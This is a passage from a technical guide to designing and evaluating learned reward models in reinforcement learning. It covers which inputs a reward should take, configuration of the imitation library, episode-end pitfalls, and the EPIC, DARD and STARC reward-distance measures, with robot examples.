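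On ALFWorld, with a smaller agent, the best learned process reward model tested gave 48.4%, slightly below the 50.0% of outcome rewards alone, while RewardFlow reached 62.8%. The benefit of step scores in the maths experiment therefore doesn't carry over to every scorer and task.

StateFactory (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*) computes the reward by comparing the current state with the goal. A language model turns each observation and the goal into lists of objects with attributes, such as "mug: hot, on the table". A program matches each object in the goal with the most similar object in the current state, averages the similarity of their attributes, and multiplies that average by how well the objects' identities match. The reward is the average of these scores over all objects in the goal. If the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet, a hot mug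 on the table might score 1 for temperature and 0.2 for location, for a reward of 0.6.

This is a state-only reward with the goal as an extra input. The language model uses the previous action to help infer the current state, but the reward doesn't score the action itself. An action log can be useful evidence about a hidden state even when it doesn't matter which action the agent took.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 2,454 runs in five text environments, using a distance based on correlation. A distance of 0 means that the predicted and true rewards rise and fall together perfectly, and 0.71 means that they are unrelated:

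| How the method represents the state | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.57 |
| Text summary | 0.43 |
| List of objects | 0.35 |
| Objects with separate attributes | 0.30 |

All four have the form R(s), so the differences come from what "the state" contains. These differences are large, since 0.57 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 and 0.30 to about 0.82.

Reward models trained on one of the five environments did well there but poorly elsewhere. The one trained on ALFWorld had a distance of 0.21 on ALFWorld and 0.62 on a shopping site (lower is better). A model trained on all five reached 0.28 overall, slightly better than StateFactory, which needed no training. However, the test suits a state-only method because the "true" reward includes no penalties for actions. It mostly rises in equal steps along an expert's run and stays at 0 for a random one.

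### A direct test of the next-state input

*Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) compares reward models with different inputs in the same system. The agent plays a game on a 10-by-10 grid in which it must read a document to learn how to defeat monsters. The game's own reward is sparse, so a small network learns to predict it, and the agent receives the prediction as an additional reward. At each stage, the agent also selects one sentence of the document as guidance.

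In the hardest version, with two monsters and the sentences in random order, the transition reward R(s,a,s') gave a win rate of 29 ± 2% over three runs. The state-action reward did worse, as did a transition reward that also received the selected sentence, but the paper shows these two results only in a bar chart, without exact numbers. The experiments didn't include a state-only reward. The best earlier method won 24% of games, and a planner with access to the game's simulator won 83%.

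In a fixed environment, R(s,a) should in theory do as well as R(s,a,s'), but the network has to learn the average reward over possible next states from limited data. It must predict whether the agent will manage to pick up an item, whereas a network given the next state only has to recognise that the item is gone. The selected sentence already guides the agent's choice of actions, and the game's reward depends on what happens in the game, so giving the sentence to the reward model as well may just have added an irrelevant input. The results come from only three runs on one game, so they are weak evidence for transition rewards in general.

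### Robots and video

Many reward models for robots receive video and an instruction but no actions, mostly because of the available data. Videos of people doing household tasks are plentiful, but they contain no motor commands, and human muscle commands wouldn't transfer to a robot anyway. Recordings from other robots do include commands, but a command for seven joints can't be used on a robot with two wheels. A video of a cup moving onto a shelf can be used across all these different bodies. Shen and colleagues list some existing progress rewards that compare camera images with a verbal description, and others that use passive videos to estimate how far apart two moments of a task are.

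Song and colleagues left out actions for the same reason in their work on computer-use agents, where some agents click, others write code, and the logs have different formats. Their training data combine human demonstrations with runs by 30 different agents. The resulting model correctly judged 82.5% of agents' runs and 84.0% of people's runs on Ubuntu, and 83.5% of runs on Android phones. Its overall accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2 given the same video. One model can therefore judge many kinds of agent, at least when the instruction concerns what appears on the screen.

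Video can show that a cup has broken or that water has spilled. It doesn't show motor torque, energy use or a firm grip that leaves no mark, so a robot's reward model can't penalise them if video is its only input.

A low frame rate adds to the problem. The simulated robot HalfCheetah acts 20 times per second, so a video with one frame per second would skip 19 of every 20 actions. The robot's control cost could total as much as 12 points between two frames. A higher frame rate would show more of the movement, but still not the force that produced it.

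The robot can record its own torques, so a designer can use the additive form again and subtract a computed effort penalty from the video score. But the designer can't estimate the penalty's weight from the videos, because they don't record the actions, and has to choose it instead. The weight is easy to get wrong. If the video model gives 1 point for a finished task and an attempt takes 1,000 steps, an effort penalty of 0.001 per step cancels the whole reward, and the robot scores just as well by not moving.

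## Building the reward model and testing the choice

A designer can make most of the choice on paper, before collecting any data, and then check it with a few experiments.

### A procedure for choosing the inputs

1. Write down every goal and every cost in ordinary words, one per line, such as "the parcel is at the door" or "don't strain the motors".
2. For each line, imagine two actions that lead to each next state with the same probability. If one of them would still be better, the reward needs the action as an input, or the state needs a trace of it, such as an energy meter. If the line concerns how a risky step turns out, and the risk may change, the reward needs the next state.
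3. For each line, name the numbers in the reward model's observation from which a program could calculate it. If there are none, add a sensor or accept that the reward will ignore that line.
4. Note whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons, and whether they record actions.
5. Note what could change the dynamics after learning, such as a new map, a new robot or a heavier load.
6. Choose the smallest form that covers the list.
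7. Fit that form, one poorer form and one richer form, and compare all three.

For the sixth step, these are reasonable starting points:

| Action costs | Data | Will the dynamics change? | Form to start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Demonstrations | Yes | R(s), with a separate shaping network during training |
| A program can calculate them | Any data that record actions | Either | g(s) − λc(a) |
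| Unknown | Demonstrations | No | R(s,a) |
| Unknown | Demonstrations | Yes | R(s,a), with demonstrations from a second environment |
| Any, and the outcomes of risky steps matter | Comparisons of short clips | Yes | R(s,a,s') |

The table has no row for learning R(s,a,s') from demonstrations and using it under new dynamics. Skalse and colleagues prove that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large. For any average rewards chosen for the state-action pairs whose dynamics have changed, some transition reward fits the old demonstrations and produces those averages under the new dynamics.

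### Setting the inputs in code

The open-source Python library imitation has a ready-made reward network, `BasicRewardNet`, with a switch for each input:

| Form | `use_state` | `use_action` | `use_next_state` |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s) | True | False | False |
| R(s') | False | False | True |
| R(s,a) | True | True | False |
| R(s,a,s') | True | True | True |

A fourth switch, `use_done`, adds a flag for the end of the episode. By default the state and action are on and the other two are off, so a designer who changes nothing gets R(s,a). Defaults also differ between copies of the code. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory documents a copy in NREL's *reward_nets module*, where the shaped version of the network has all four inputs on. It is safer to write out every switch:

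```python
from imitation.rewards.reward_nets import BasicShapedRewardNet

net = BasicShapedRewardNet(
    obs_space, action_space,
    use_state=True, use_action=False,
    use_next_state=False, use_done=False,
    discount_factor=0.9,
)
reward = net.base    # the learned R(s), without the shaping
```

As in AIRL, one network (the base) learns the reward and another learns the potential. The switches affect only the base. The potential network always receives both states, so the sum depends on the next state even with `use_next_state=False`.

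The discount is easy to overlook because it defaults to 0.99. In the two-state world, the expert's discount is 0.9, so an otherwise perfect fit with 0.99 would give a reward gap of 0.91 between the states instead of 1.

For a state reward with a known action cost, the designer writes a small class:

```python
from imitation.rewards.reward_nets import BasicRewardNet, RewardNet

class StateMinusEffort(RewardNet):
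    def __init__(self, obs_space, action_space, weight):
        super().__init__(obs_space, action_space)
        self.g = BasicRewardNet(obs_space, action_space, use_action=False)
        self.weight = weight

    def forward(self, state, action, next_state, done):
        effort = (action ** 2).sum(dim=-1)
        return self.g(state, action, next_state, done) - self.weight * effort
```

A wrapper called `RewardVecEnvWrapper` replaces the environment's own reward with the network's, so that a new agent can train on it. The `imitation` guide *Reward Networks* also describes a wrapper that rescales the network's output to a standard mean and spread, which makes training more stable. The effort penalty should be inside the network before the output is rescaled. If the state reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, rescaling it to 1 multiplies the reward by five, so a penalty added afterwards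 has only a fifth of its intended weight relative to the state reward.

### The episode-end input

In many tasks, the episode-end flag is almost enough to distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's. In Cart Pole, where only failure ends an episode early, AIRL's classifier can tell an unskilled agent from an expert by the flag alone, without learning anything about the pole's angle. If the same reward later trains an agent in a simulation that continues after a fall, the flag stays off and the agent receives no penalty for a fallen pole.

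Turning off the flag doesn't fully solve this, because the length of the episode also carries information. Demonstrations don't determine what constant is added to the reward. That constant is harmless when the task never ends, but it matters a great deal in Cart Pole, where the episode ends when the pole falls. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step is worth 6.5 if the pole falls after ten steps and 10 if it never falls, so the agent learns to balance. With −1 on every step, it does best to drop the pole immediately. When episodes end on success instead, a constant of −1 makes the agent hurry, and a constant of 1 gives it a reason never to finish.

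A good score in such an environment is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has learned the task. The documentation for the imitation library mentions a published correction for this bias, but warns that the correction only lets all algorithms exploit the leak equally. The documentation strongly recommends evaluating reward learning only in environments with fixed-length episodes, as Christiano and colleagues did.

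Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that when a time limit is imposed for practical reasons, the last state before the cut-off isn't a terminal state, because the task could have continued. If the software sets the same flag for cut-offs and terminal states, the flag is on at the end of a perfect run as well as at a fall.

The shaping network needs to take real endings into account. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states. Otherwise, its last term would not cancel. In the library's sign convention, a final state with a potential of 5 would add 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the last step's reward, which rewards the agent for ending the episode there.

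### Prediction on held-out data

The easiest test is to set some data aside and check how well each form of the reward function predicts it. If the data are demonstrations, this test can't distinguish rewards that differ by shaping, such as the true reward and log π in the two-state world, because they give every held-out move the same likelihood. Held-out comparisons of short clips can distinguish them, unlike comparisons of whole runs from one starting state.

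A reward model with a missing input can also match the accuracy of the correct one. For the expert who loses 0.5 on every switch, the state-only fit and the correct model both make state 1 the more likely destination from either state, so both predict 79.9% of moves correctly. Their average log-likelihoods per move differ, at −0.502 for the state-only reward and −0.487 for the correct one. The designer should therefore compare likelihoods, and should expect to need several hundred moves to see a difference this small.

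### Shuffling or removing an input

A designer can test whether a fitted model relies on an input by shuffling that input's values across the test examples. If the predictions barely change, the model probably makes little use of that input.

Shuffling an input to test its importance can mislead when inputs overlap. A model that receives s, a and s' can detect a switch by comparing the two states, so shuffling the action may change nothing even though switching lowers the reward. Shuffling also creates impossible steps, such as staying in state 0 and arriving in state 1. The model's output for these steps is arbitrary, which can make the input look more important than it is.

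Removing the input and refitting the model avoids impossible steps, but the new model may rely on the remaining inputs instead, as Tien and colleagues' model relied on the spoon's position when they hid the food. Its predictions may then get only slightly worse while the behaviour of an agent trained on the reward gets much worse.

### Retraining an agent

A stricter test is to freeze the reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, did this in a version of the point maze, first with the wall where it had been during reward learning and then with the wall moved. These are the average true returns, where higher is better:

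| Reward | Agent trained alongside the reward | New agent, same wall | New agent, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to known reward values | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Each AIRL reward looks excellent when evaluated with the agent that trained alongside it, but a new agent trained on either one fails. This happens even with the wall in its original place, so the poor results with the moved wall don't show that the choice of inputs was wrong. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the state-only version nearly matched the true reward after the wall moved, so the results depend heavily on how the training goes. A designer should always train a new agent in the original environment before changing the dynamics.

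The two rewards in the middle rows transferred well. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) describes the learned rewards in that study as taking the state, action and next state as inputs. The extra inputs evidently did no harm when the data were reward values or comparisons with simulated, consistent answers.

Retraining can also give the wrong verdict on a reward. A new agent may fail on a correct reward because the learning algorithm is weak, so it helps to train another agent on a simple reward that is known to work. A new agent may also succeed with a wrong reward. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

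The changes to the dynamics should therefore resemble those the designer expects, and at least one should block the agent's preferred route. In the two-state world, swapping the two actions revealed the flaw in using log π as the reward, but a 1% failure rate barely did.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers have also developed ways to compare reward functions without training an agent. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, first removes potential shaping:

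C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γM̄.

Here M(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, over actions and next states drawn independently of each other, and M̄ is the average of M over all states. A potential on s shifts R and M(s) by the same amount, so subtracting M(s) cancels it. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is unaffected by scale and added constants. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

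In the two-state world, the adjusted true reward is 0.45 for any step that arrives in state 1 and −0.45 for any other. Adjusting log π gives 0.45 for the two actions that originally led to state 1 and −0.45 for the other two. The distance between them depends entirely on which steps are in the sample:

| Steps in the sample | EPIC distance between the true reward and log π |
|---|---|
| Those possible in the original world | 0 |
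| All eight conceivable steps | 0.71 |
| Those possible after the two actions swap effects | 1 |

A small EPIC distance limits the loss in new environments only if the sample covers the steps that agents take there. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward that matches the true one except near a rarely visited spot, which it rates above the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on a random agent's steps, and 0.397 when the sample also included an expert's steps.

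EPIC's averages also include transitions that can't occur, where a learned reward can have any value. Suppose a network is correct on every transition except an impossible one, choosing to stay in state 0 but arriving in state 1, where it outputs 4 instead of 0. Its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.71, even when the sample contains only possible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues point out that computing EPIC for a home robot would require the reward for teleporting across the room.

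They proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which also removes shaping but draws next states from a model of the dynamics. They compared the two measures on Reacher, a simulated robot arm whose true reward penalises large actions:

| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, shaped, with random values on impossible steps | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
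| Fitted to shaped reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the worst of these rewards as closest to the true reward. DARD ranks them correctly, but its distance rises only from 0.050 to 0.064 while the return falls by more than half. DARD also assumes that the dynamics stay the same, and it works poorly when neighbouring steps all earn similar rewards, as with a smooth reward and very short time steps.

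Missing data cause a related problem. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. In the paper's simulation of eight states with random shaping, EPIC's adjusted value for one step should always have been 0, but with 77% of the transitions missing, it varied with a standard deviation of 7.36. The paper's own measure, which adds further averages over observed steps, was more stable.

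STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, removes S'-redistribution as well as shaping and scale. One version replaces each reward by

c(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')] − V(s),

where V is the value function of any fixed policy, for instance one that acts at random. Impossible transitions drop out because their probability is zero. The distance is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

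The STARC distance applies to the dynamics the designer puts into the formula. Between the true reward and log π, it is 0 in the original two-state world and as large as possible after the actions swap effects, so a designer who expects the dynamics to change should use the new ones. In 49,152 comparisons in random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the reward lost by optimising the wrong function, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

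In large environments, STARC has to estimate V, and Nyanhongo and colleagues consider the computation this takes too close to that of training an agent. Sampling noise also inflates the distances. On Reacher, the estimated distance was 0.90 for a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping, when it should have been 0, and 1.71 for the negated reward. Such estimates can be used to rank candidate rewards, but not to establish that one is equivalent to the true reward.

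All three measures need a second reward to compare with, and outside benchmarks the true reward is unknown. A designer can still measure the distance between the candidate with the extra input and the one without it. If the distance is small under the expected dynamics, the extra input hardly matters there. If it is large, the designer can find out which candidate is better only by retraining or collecting more data.

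### A delivery robot whose map will change

An operator drives a robot through a building to deliver parcels, and the company will soon move some of the walls. The list has one item, "the parcel is at its destination". Two actions with the same consequences are equally good, so the reward doesn't need the action as an input.

The observation has to include the destination. If it contains only the robot's coordinates, the model will learn to reward the old customer's door. The data are demonstrations and the dynamics will change, so the designer starts with R(s) and a shaping network. Episodes should have a fixed length, with the robot waiting at the door after a delivery. If they ended on arrival, the agent would never collect R(s) for the arrival state, and the designer would need R(s') instead.

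Suppose reaching the door is worth 10, and from one junction the door is four steps away by the left corridor and five by the right. At γ = 0.9 the two routes are worth 6.56 and 5.90. A state-action reward can fit the demonstrations by giving 0 for turning left, −0.66 for turning right and 0 for every later step towards the door. If a new wall then blocks the left corridor, an agent with the state-only reward turns right, but an agent with this state-action reward keeps driving into the wall, because doing so earns 0 and turning right earns −0.66.

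The poorer form could be a single weight on "has arrived", and the richer form R(s,a). If R(s,a) predicts held-out drives clearly better than the single weight, the operator probably cares about something missing from the list, such as sharp turns. If R(s) beats the single weight, some places are worth avoiding, perhaps because the floor is wet. The observation should then include whether the floor is wet, not just the coordinates, because the wet area's coordinates may change with the map. The final test is to train new agents on the old map, then with a corridor closed, and then with a shortcut opened.

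### A robot arm that stays in one cell

Suppose a factory arm should move parts into a tray without straining its motors. Different combinations of torques can produce the same movement, for example when two motors work against each other. The reward should be higher for the gentler combinations, so it needs the torques as an input.

For many arms, the action is a target position, and a built-in controller chooses the torques. The designer then has to add the torques measured by the sensors to the observation. The demonstrations need the same measurements. If people guide the arm by hand, the log records where it went but not the torques the motors would have needed.

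The additive form is the better choice, even though any state-action reward that fits the demonstrations would train the right behaviour while the arm, the parts and the cell stay the same. It has fewer parameters to learn, and the cell rarely stays the same for long. A heavier part, for example, changes the dynamics, but a true torque penalty remains valid.

Here the poorer form is R(s) and the richer is an unrestricted R(s,a). After retraining, the designer should record success and total torque separately, because a combined score could hide a poor trade-off. Retraining is also a better test than DARD for this arm because the arm acts many times a second and its reward changes little from one step to the next.

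### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the action clearly improves the likelihood of held-out data | A missing action cost, or a habit of the expert | Add a cost that a program can calculate, and check it on new data |
| The richer form fits the training data better and held-out data worse | Too little data for the extra inputs | Return to the smaller form or collect more data |
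| Good predictions, but a new agent behaves oddly and earns a high learned reward | A feature that merely accompanies good behaviour | Remove it if it is irrelevant, otherwise collect data in which it varies separately |
| The agent trained alongside the reward does well, and a new one fails in the same environment | The reward is reliable only on the first agent's steps | Include steps from earlier and clumsier agents in training |
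| A new agent succeeds in the old environment and fails in the changed one | Shaping stored under the actions, or a cost missing from R(s) | Use a separate shaping network, a known action cost or a second environment |
| The agent ends episodes early or avoids finishing | The constant in the reward, or the episode-end input | Fix the episode length and turn off `use_done` |
| The agent hardly moves | An effort weight that is too large | Compare the total effort cost of one success with the reward for it |
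| A large EPIC distance, but a new agent does well | Arbitrary values on impossible transitions | Use DARD, or STARC with the expected dynamics |
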